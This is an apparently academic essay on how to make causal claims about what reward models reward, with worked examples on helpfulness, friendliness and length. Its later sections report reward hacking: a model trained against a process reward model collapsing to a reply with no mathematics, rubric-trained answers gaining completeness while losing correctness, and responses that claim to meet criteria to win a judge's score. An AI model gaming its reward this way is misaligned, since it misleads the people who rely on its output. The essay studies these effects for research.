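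The ratings are so similar partly because of how the guidelines define them. Helpfulness is an "overall quality rating", and a response gets the top score for correctness only if it does everything the prompt asks and leaves out no necessary detail. A rater who has just given a response 4 for correctness has little reason to give it less for helpfulness. The same people gave both ratings, so a good general impression of a response could also have raised both.

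Some combinations of qualities are missing from such data only because they are rare. An explanation of why egg proteins solidify may be correct but of little use to a cook, and researchers can commission more responses like that. Other combinations are impossible. If helpfulness consists of being correct, relevant, complete, clear and suitably brief, no response can have all these qualities and be unhelpful. Overlap fails in both cases, but collecting more data helps only when the missing combination is rare.

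If two responses are equally correct but differ in helpfulness, they must also differ in something else, such as brevity or tone, unless the raters made a mistake. So when an analyst holds correctness fixed, the estimated effect of helpfulness is the effect of brevity, tone and rating errors. Similarly, when we held HDL fixed, the estimated effect of total cholesterol was the effect of LDL.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list assumptions that would let us predict from recorded preferences how people would judge new responses. Besides consistency and the absence of confounding, they require every prompt and pair of responses to have some chance of appearing. Whole texts can't realistically meet that last requirement, so they replace it with the assumptions that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects people's preferences, and that every combination of those features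 can occur.

Helpfulness doesn't fit easily into such a set. If the set contains helpfulness and all its parts, some combinations are impossible. If it contains only the parts, they already account for people's preferences without helpfulness. If it contains helpfulness without the parts, people would have to find two equally helpful responses equally good, however much they differ in correctness or clarity.

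Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured how much harm a strong but imperfect correlation does. They scored each response by adding a quarter of its truthfulness rating to three quarters of its rating for following instructions. They then trained reward models on preferences based on these scores, using training data in which the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0 to 0.9. On new responses where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5 per cent for the model trained without correlation to 57.8 per cent for the one trained with the strongest. On new responses that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would hardly notice the problem. The correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2 is higher than any they tried.

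Overlap can also fail when the people judging each quality write different kinds of prompts. In the HH-RLHF dataset, people who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while people who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A reward model trained on these data learns little about how the first group would judge a response to a dangerous request, and it is debatable whether refusing such a request is helpful at all. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset with artificial labels for the missing cases. When they left these cases out of the training data, the three designs they tested got slightly under 55 per cent of them right, barely better than chance. All three improved when the training data included some of these cases.

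### Adjusting for the rest of a text

Most datasets don't have separate ratings for each quality. Analysts can instead compare texts with similar embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text. But as with sentiment, a good summary also captures the treatment, so few texts that differ in the treatment have similar embeddings. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) work out how severe this problem is and propose a remedy in *The Confounder Trap*.

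In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know how positive reviews affect purchases. Books and films may sell at different rates and attract different reviews, so the summary of a review has to record the kind of product. But a summary of the whole review will also record the treatment, which is whether the reviewer wrote "loved" or "hated".

Neubrander and colleagues prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate anyone could achieve when guessing the treatment from the summary. For each text, we can also ask how likely it is to be a treated one, given its summary. The share of texts for which this probability lies between α and 1 − α is at most

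R / α

If a classifier guesses the treatment correctly 99 per cent of the time, R is at most 0.01. With α set to 0.1, at most 10 per cent of the texts have a treatment probability between 10 and 90 per cent. The summaries of the other texts nearly determine the treatment, so the analyst will find few good matches for them.

Neubrander and colleagues hide the words that define the treatment before they make the summary, so that the summary no longer depends on whether the reviewer "loved" or "hated" the product. Removing everything that predicts the treatment would be a mistake, because that could include the product category, which the analyst needs to adjust for. They prove that deleting the words that define the treatment preserves overlap if the remaining text is related to the treatment only through the features that need adjustment. In their simulations, hiding the words also reduced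 bias.

To use this method for helpfulness, we would need to know which words to hide. In "Nine minutes for a firm yolk, six for a soft one", the information makes the answer helpful, and deleting it leaves little to compare. Neubrander and colleagues also assume that the treatment has no hidden versions, and that treated and untreated texts overlap in the features we need to adjust for. Their method can restore overlap that a poor summary has destroyed. But if those features include correctness, clarity and the other parts of helpfulness, we can tell which responses are helpful even from a perfect summary, so there is no overlap to restore.

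### Changing one part at a time

A developer could work with the parts of helpfulness instead of helpfulness itself. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this with CROME, a method for training reward models. They divide a response's features into those that determine its quality, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the features that determine quality. A language model lists these features, then rewrites responses to improve or worsen one of them while changing the others as little as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

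Srivastava and colleagues accept that they can't produce perfect counterfactual pairs, and that spurious features may change along with the intended one. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. They therefore train the reward model on the same two answers under an unrelated question, labeled as a tie. If two answers about eggs are paired with a question about tax, neither is useful, so a preference between them would have to come from something like length. They hope that a reward model trained to ignore this difference under the tax question will also ignore it under the egg question.

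CROME improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 per cent, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. This is good evidence that the pairs are useful for training. It doesn't show whether each pair changed only one quality, because training on a pair in which both correctness and completeness improved would still produce the right preference.

Some parts of helpfulness are easy to change separately. Replacing "two minutes" with "nine minutes" corrects the egg answer and changes little else. Completeness is harder to change alone, because anything an editor adds makes the answer longer and is itself correct or incorrect, relevant or irrelevant. People may also disagree about which features are spurious. Srivastava and colleagues call length spurious, but brevity made the answer "No" more helpful in the HelpSteer2 guidelines. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect the ideal conciseness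 to differ between a summary and a piece of creative writing. So CROME's users still need to decide which qualities make an answer good, and by default they leave that decision to a language model.

### Reward models that contain a helpfulness score

Some reward models predict ratings for several qualities and then combine them, so helpfulness appears inside the model as a number. This makes it possible to change "helpfulness" directly and leave the wording alone, as in the Lady Nature experiment. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings. To test it on RewardBench, they combined the predictions using weights they had found by searching for the best ones:

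score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.40 × verbosity

If we raise the predicted helpfulness by 1 and hold the other four predictions fixed, the score rises by 0.65. Nothing about this intervention is ambiguous, but it may not correspond to any edit that a person could make. Among the human ratings, an extra point of helpfulness goes with about 0.94 extra points of correctness. If an edit follows this pattern and leaves the other three predictions alone, the score rises by

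0.65 + 0.80 × 0.94 = 1.40

So one more point of helpfulness raises this model's reward by 0.65 if correctness stays fixed, or by about 1.4 if correctness rises with it. We also shouldn't read much into the 0.65, because moving weight between two nearly identical ratings hardly affects the scores. For a larger model, Wang and colleagues used weights of 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.74 for correctness.

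Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a more elaborate version of this design. It is ArmoRM, the reward model that scored most of the rewrites quoted in earlier sections. It predicts 19 ratings taken from several datasets. Most of them rise with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple λ of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. A second network then computes a weight g for each rating from the prompt:

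score = Σ g(prompt) × (rating − λ × verbosity)

The sum runs over the 19 ratings, each with its own g and λ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They let safety count more when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and helpfulness count more when someone needs help with mathematics. Even a precisely defined increase in the helpfulness rating therefore affects the score differently for different prompts.

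ArmoRM also has two ratings called helpfulness. The HelpSteer rating comes from 200 people in the United States who followed one set of guidelines, and the UltraFeedback rating comes from GPT-4, which followed a different set. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the two ratings separate because the judges and criteria were different. The question of how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness can therefore have two answers, and there is no more reason to call one rating helpfulness than the other.

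An informal online audit tested whether each of the 19 ratings was higher for the response people had preferred. A rating passed if this was true at least 65 per cent of the time. Only one rating passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, though some of those that failed on HH-RLHF still did better than chance. The audit gives a plausible explanation, which is that responses in HH-RLHF tend to differ in many qualities at once, and people judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A rating that accurately measured one quality could therefore often be higher for the response people rejected.

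But the audit gave some of the ratings names such as "engagement", "relevance" and "depth". None of these names appears in the list of 19 by Wang, Xiong and colleagues or in the code published with the model on Hugging Face, so at least some of the audit's names must be wrong. The counts of 1, 17 and 18 don't depend on the names, but the audit's conclusions about particular qualities do, including its finding that the "helpfulness" rating favoured the wrong response in 57 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs.

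## What the cases imply for saying what a reward model really rewards

Obesity, total cholesterol and the four response qualities are all ambiguous causes, but for different reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Case | What is ambiguous | Can we reduce the ambiguity? | A causal claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | The means of change: diet, exercise, surgery or illness | Yes, by naming a programme, but we then get the programme's effect | A stated exercise programme changes the death rate by some amount |
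| Total cholesterol | Mixed components: LDL and HDL | Yes, by measuring them separately | Raising LDL raises the risk of heart disease |
| Sentiment | The definition: whether ratings, facts and degree of enthusiasm belong to it | Partly, with a longer instruction and a named rewriter | GPT-4o's rewriting under a fixed instruction has a definite average effect on the score |
| Length | Mixed components: information and padding | Mostly, by fixing the content, though examples and summaries are borderline | Padding a correct mathematics answer makes several newer reward models choose it less often |
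| Complexity | The definition, and the context: who is reading | Yes, by naming a feature and a reader, but fewer people may care about the result | Adding technical terms to answers for beginners has a definite average effect |
| Helpfulness | Constitution: which parts it has, and which of them changes | Partly, by changing one part at a time | Correcting one stated error, with the other wording unchanged, has a definite effect |

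Every claim that holds up is narrower than the original. Cardiologists lose little by switching from total cholesterol to LDL, because they want to lower LDL anyway. But someone who asked whether a reward model rewards complexity may not care whether it rewards technical terms.

### Four things "really rewards" can mean

The claim "this reward model really rewards friendliness" could describe a correlation, the effect of a particular kind of edit, an effect that holds across versions, or a fact about the network's internal workings. Each needs its own evidence.

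To measure the correlation between friendliness and reward, we need labelled responses and their scores, preferably with friendly and unfriendly responses to the same prompts. But we can't infer from that correlation how the reward would change if somebody made a response friendlier. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show this with a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Each of 512 prompts has 16 possible responses, and a response's chance of earning a reward depends only on its hidden quality. Some responses also have an irrelevant trait, which is more common among the good ones. The trait therefore correlates with higher rewards, even though adding or removing it would never change the reward. Conversely, adding praise might always raise a response's score, yet the friendly responses in a dataset might score no higher than the rest because they contain more mistakes.

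To find the effect of an edit, we need a fixed instruction, a named rewriter and a way to deal with off-target changes (RATE uses a second rewrite). The result applies to that edit. The first friendliness team's average of +0.62 was correct, even though one of the three kinds of edit it covered lowered the score.

To claim that an effect holds across versions of a quality, we have to test the versions separately on the same prompts and say how much variation we are willing to ignore. It helps if several people propose versions independently, since one person listing ways of being friendly may think only of greetings. Nobody can test every version, so an untested one may turn out differently. But if twenty very different ways of being friendly all raise the score by about the same amount, we can reasonably expect the next one to do the same.

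Someone who says that the reward model represents friendliness internally needs to find a quantity in the network that follows people's judgements of friendliness across greetings, praise and softened corrections, and show that changing it directly changes the score. Consistent results from editing responses don't establish that such a quantity exists, because greetings and praise could raise the score through unrelated parts of the network. Finding a quantity that follows people's judgements also doesn't show that friendlier text scores higher. It might have no effect on the score, or raise it for one prompt and lower it for another.

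Evidence from inside a language model can easily amount to another correlation. Soubki and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to track 15 of 32,768 features in a small Qwen model as it trained on school mathematics problems. Features that had been more active in correct answers generally became even more active, and those that had been more active in wrong answers became less active. But the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the researchers didn't need to know what any of the features represented. We would have to check a feature's meaning separately before saying that it represents friendliness, as the doubtful labels in the ArmoRM audit also suggest.

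### What training does with the versions

RATE measures a reward model on its own. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how the measured sensitivity carries over to a language model trained on the scores. One reason is that an average is taken over a fixed mix of versions, and training changes the mix.

Soubki and colleagues derive an equation for how a trait spreads in training. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, such as 1 for a response with praise and 0 for one without. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the output's probability. If the way of measuring s stays the same, then

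change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more probable. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It explains why the irrelevant trait in their simulation spread. It also covers traits that a breeder never selected. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

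The equation accounts for one training step at a time. Soubki and colleagues say it can't forecast a whole training run, and the friendliness example shows why. Suppose a language model gives students feedback on their mistakes. Half of its responses are plain and half are friendly, with the second team's mix of greetings, praise and softened corrections, so the friendly ones score 0.27 less on average. A developer who knew only this average would expect training to make the feedback less friendly.

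Developers usually train for a high score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result under this objective is

new share = old share × exp(score / β) / total

where the total makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. If we count a plain response as 0 and use the same invented effects as before, the shares are:

| Response | Before training | Strong penalty (β = 2) | Weak penalty (β = 0.5) |
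|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Greeting | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Praise | 5% | 11% | 56% |
| Softened correction | 30% | 21% | 3% |

With a strong penalty, training changes little and friendliness falls slightly, as expected from the average effect. With a weak penalty, friendly responses rise from 50 to 72 per cent, and most of them now praise the student. Praise was the rarest form of friendliness at the start, but it raises the reward most. Estimating the average effect of friendliness again with the new mix would give about +1.17 instead of −0.27, even though the reward model hadn't changed.

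Real training runs sometimes narrow far more than this. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. One of them, from Qwen, mainly penalizes wrong steps. A language model trained against it ended up giving the same reply every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reply contains no mathematics, so it has no wrong steps to penalize. Training against a Skywork model led to elaborate but flawed reasoning. The researchers found that rephrasing these solutions lowered their scores, and they attribute 43 per cent of the gain in reward to style.

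A reward meant for a broad quality can also end up favouring only one part of it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on medical questions, with a rubric (a checklist of criteria) for each question. Another language model checked the answers against the rubric, and its verdicts determined the reward. Three stronger models then used seven-point scales to compare answers from before and after training. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. When these judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 86 per cent of the questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78 per cent.

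The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't retrain the model with differently weighted rubrics. Another shortcut is for a response to claim that it meets the criteria. According to *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model judge can give such responses high scores, so the researchers regraded them with an instruction not to reward these claims alone.

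The goblins in ChatGPT are a milder case. The "Nerdy" personality was supposed to be playful with language, which can take many forms, such as puns, odd comparisons and mock solemnity. OpenAI found that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". ChatGPT had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common in training samples with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit. It didn't compare the rewards for creatures with those for other kinds of playfulness, so we don't know whether creatures earned the highest reward or just earned a high one and were already common.

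Training can only favour a version that the language model sometimes produces. In the formula above, a version with a starting share of zero stays at zero, however high its score would be. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a common result in which a language model can't yet solve its problems but can put its answers in the required box, so training improves the boxes while the answers stay wrong. "The best-paid version" should therefore be "the best-paid version that the language model sometimes produces".

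Chance also affects which behaviour a reward produces. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from the user, which was sometimes wrong, so the model could earn the reward by doing the arithmetic or by copying the hint. When hints were right at least half the time, five of nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The other four did not, even though some had trained with equally reliable hints. No run produced such a model when hints were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time. Knowing exactly what the reward depended on was therefore not enough to predict which behaviour a particular run would produce.

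### Replacing broad qualities with narrow behaviours

If broad qualities hide so much, we could explain scores through narrower behaviours instead. He and colleagues built RewardExplainer, a system that proposes behaviours such as "restates the original equation before solving it". They test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring of two responses and removing it from the higher-scoring one.

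He and colleagues compared RewardExplainer with a method from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025), which uses 15 preset qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and verbosity. GPT-4o chose three of these for each of 300 pairs of responses. On the reward model FsfairX, 21 per cent of the preset explanations passed both tests, compared with 48 per cent of RewardExplainer's. The gap was similar for two other reward models.

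This suggests that narrow behaviours make better explanations, but the gap has other possible causes. The most important is that He and colleagues trained RewardExplainer on the outcomes of the same kind of test. Before that training stage, RewardExplainer already proposed narrow behaviours, and 32 per cent of them passed. So about 16 of the 27 percentage points came from training on test outcomes, and at most 11 came from narrowness.

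The editing instructions also put broad qualities at a disadvantage. Under them, the editor must not add facts or reasoning, fix mistakes or improve the response generally, and must return nothing if a small local edit won't do. An editor can easily add a heading under these rules, but can hardly make a response more correct or informative. With the preset qualities, the edit to the lower-scoring response succeeded only 27 per cent of the time. Random changes to the score should raise it about half the time, so in many cases the editor may not have made a usable edit.

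The test counts any change in the right direction, however small, which makes it easier for both methods to pass. The choice of responses also makes it easier, because one response in each pair was chosen for its higher score, and a clumsy edit is likely to lower that score whatever behaviour the editor meant to remove. Trying random edits on the same pairs would show how many explanations pass for this reason.

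Even a narrow behaviour can take different forms. He and colleagues test the behaviour of answering directly before giving context. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response is a muddled paragraph that refers to cattle's wings. The editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. That sentence is direct, but it also gives the right answer more clearly than anything else in the response. In the higher-scoring response, the editor moved the correct answer from the beginning to the end, and the score fell only from 7.06 to 5.75. This edit is better evidence about directness because the answer stayed correct.

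The size of the effect can also depend heavily on the response. For a question about mixing red and blue paint, one proposed behaviour was leaving out conversational padding. Removing padding from the chatty response raised its score by 0.27, while adding padding to the tidy one lowered its score by 3.28. The explanation passes, but a pass doesn't show that the second effect was about twelve times as large as the first.

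Narrow behaviours are clearly useful for repairing reward models. He and colleagues had GPT-4o add unwanted behaviours, such as padding or a show of precision, to responses that people had rejected, and then trained the reward models to keep preferring the better response. FsfairX's score on a test of such shortcuts rose from 70.2 to 77.8. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it only to 74.8, so targeting the behaviours accounted for 3.0 of the 7.6 points gained.

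### What a defensible report contains

A researcher who still wants to say something about friendliness should give the editing instruction and name the rewriter. The report should also list the versions tried, the features held fixed and the kinds of prompts used, and show the effect of each version next to the average. Suppose the loose claim is "this reward model penalizes friendliness". Using the second team's invented figures, a better report might read:

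GPT-4o edited 500 responses to students' mistakes, following separate instructions to add a one-line greeting, praise the student's question or soften the correction. It kept all other wording the same, except that softening a correction also changed "wrong" to "nearly right". On average, greetings raised the score by 0.2, praise raised it by 1.5 and softened corrections lowered it by 0.8. If 30 per cent of edits add a greeting, 10 per cent add praise and 60 per cent soften a correction, the average change is −0.27. The test didn't cover jokes, apologies or emoji.

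Anyone who reads this can work out the average for a different mix. They can also see, as they couldn't from the loose claim, that "nearly right" may be false, so the drop of 0.8 may be a penalty for misinforming the student rather than for being gentle. A researcher could test this by changing "That's wrong" to "That's wrong, but it's an easy mistake to make", which is gentler but still tells the student the answer is wrong.

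A score has no natural unit, so the effects are easier to interpret as predicted preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with praise has an 82 per cent chance of being preferred to the same response without it. The figure is 55 per cent for a greeting and 31 per cent for a softened correction. Real effects would vary between prompts, so the report should give both the average change in score and how often each edit raised it.

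If developers plan to train on the scores, the report should also state how often the starting language model already uses each version. The average of −0.27 would have misled the developer in the earlier example. The separate effects and starting shares would have shown that a highly rewarded version already appeared in 5 per cent of responses. This wouldn't have been enough to predict the result of training, but it would have given the developer a reason to watch for praise.

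Such a report takes more work than giving a single number. The hardest part is deciding which versions to try. A reader may know of one that the researcher missed, which is a good reason to publish the edited texts too.

### Why keep broad qualities at all

People want chatbots to be friendly and helpful. They don't care much about one-line greetings as such, and a list of two hundred narrow effects wouldn't tell them whether a reward model suits their purposes. He and colleagues also needed broader descriptions. They collected narrow explanations for 100 pairs of responses and grouped them into 15 general preferences of a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. One is a preference for friendly, validating conversation, which is close to the quality they might have started with. Some of the 15 conflict with each other. The reward model favours plain answers with little extra commentary, but it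 sometimes favours added bulk that contributes little information. A summary like this is a useful guide to what to test next, as long as nobody treats each item as an effect of a fixed size.

Broad qualities also let researchers compare reward models. Jiang and colleagues apply the same 15 qualities to every model and count how often an edit to each quality reverses a preference. They can then report, for example, that one reward model is more sensitive to privacy risks than another. Such comparisons are harder with RewardExplainer, because it trains a separate explainer for each reward model and may describe each one in different terms.

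Comparing reward models on the same edited texts is fair, but the result still depends on the mix of versions of friendliness in those texts. Suppose a second reward model adds 0.4 for any kind of friendliness, whether it is a greeting, praise or a softened correction. The original model would appear to reward friendliness more than the second on the customer-service team's edits (0.62 versus 0.4) but less on the feedback team's edits (−0.27 versus 0.4), so the teams would rank the two models in opposite orders.

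For the second reward model, though, "it rewards friendliness" is a good claim, because the effect is the same for all three versions and the mix doesn't matter. Some real effects may come close to this. For instance, all five of Soumik's judges usually chose complete answers over truncated ones, even though truncation had removed different information from different answers.

The claim would also be a better guide to training. If the language model that gives feedback to students were trained on the second reward model with the weak penalty, the share of its responses that are friendly would rise from 50 to 69 per cent, close to the 72 per cent under the original. But the mix of greetings, praise and softened corrections would stay the same, so only 10 per cent of the friendly responses would praise the student, compared with 78 per cent under the original reward model.
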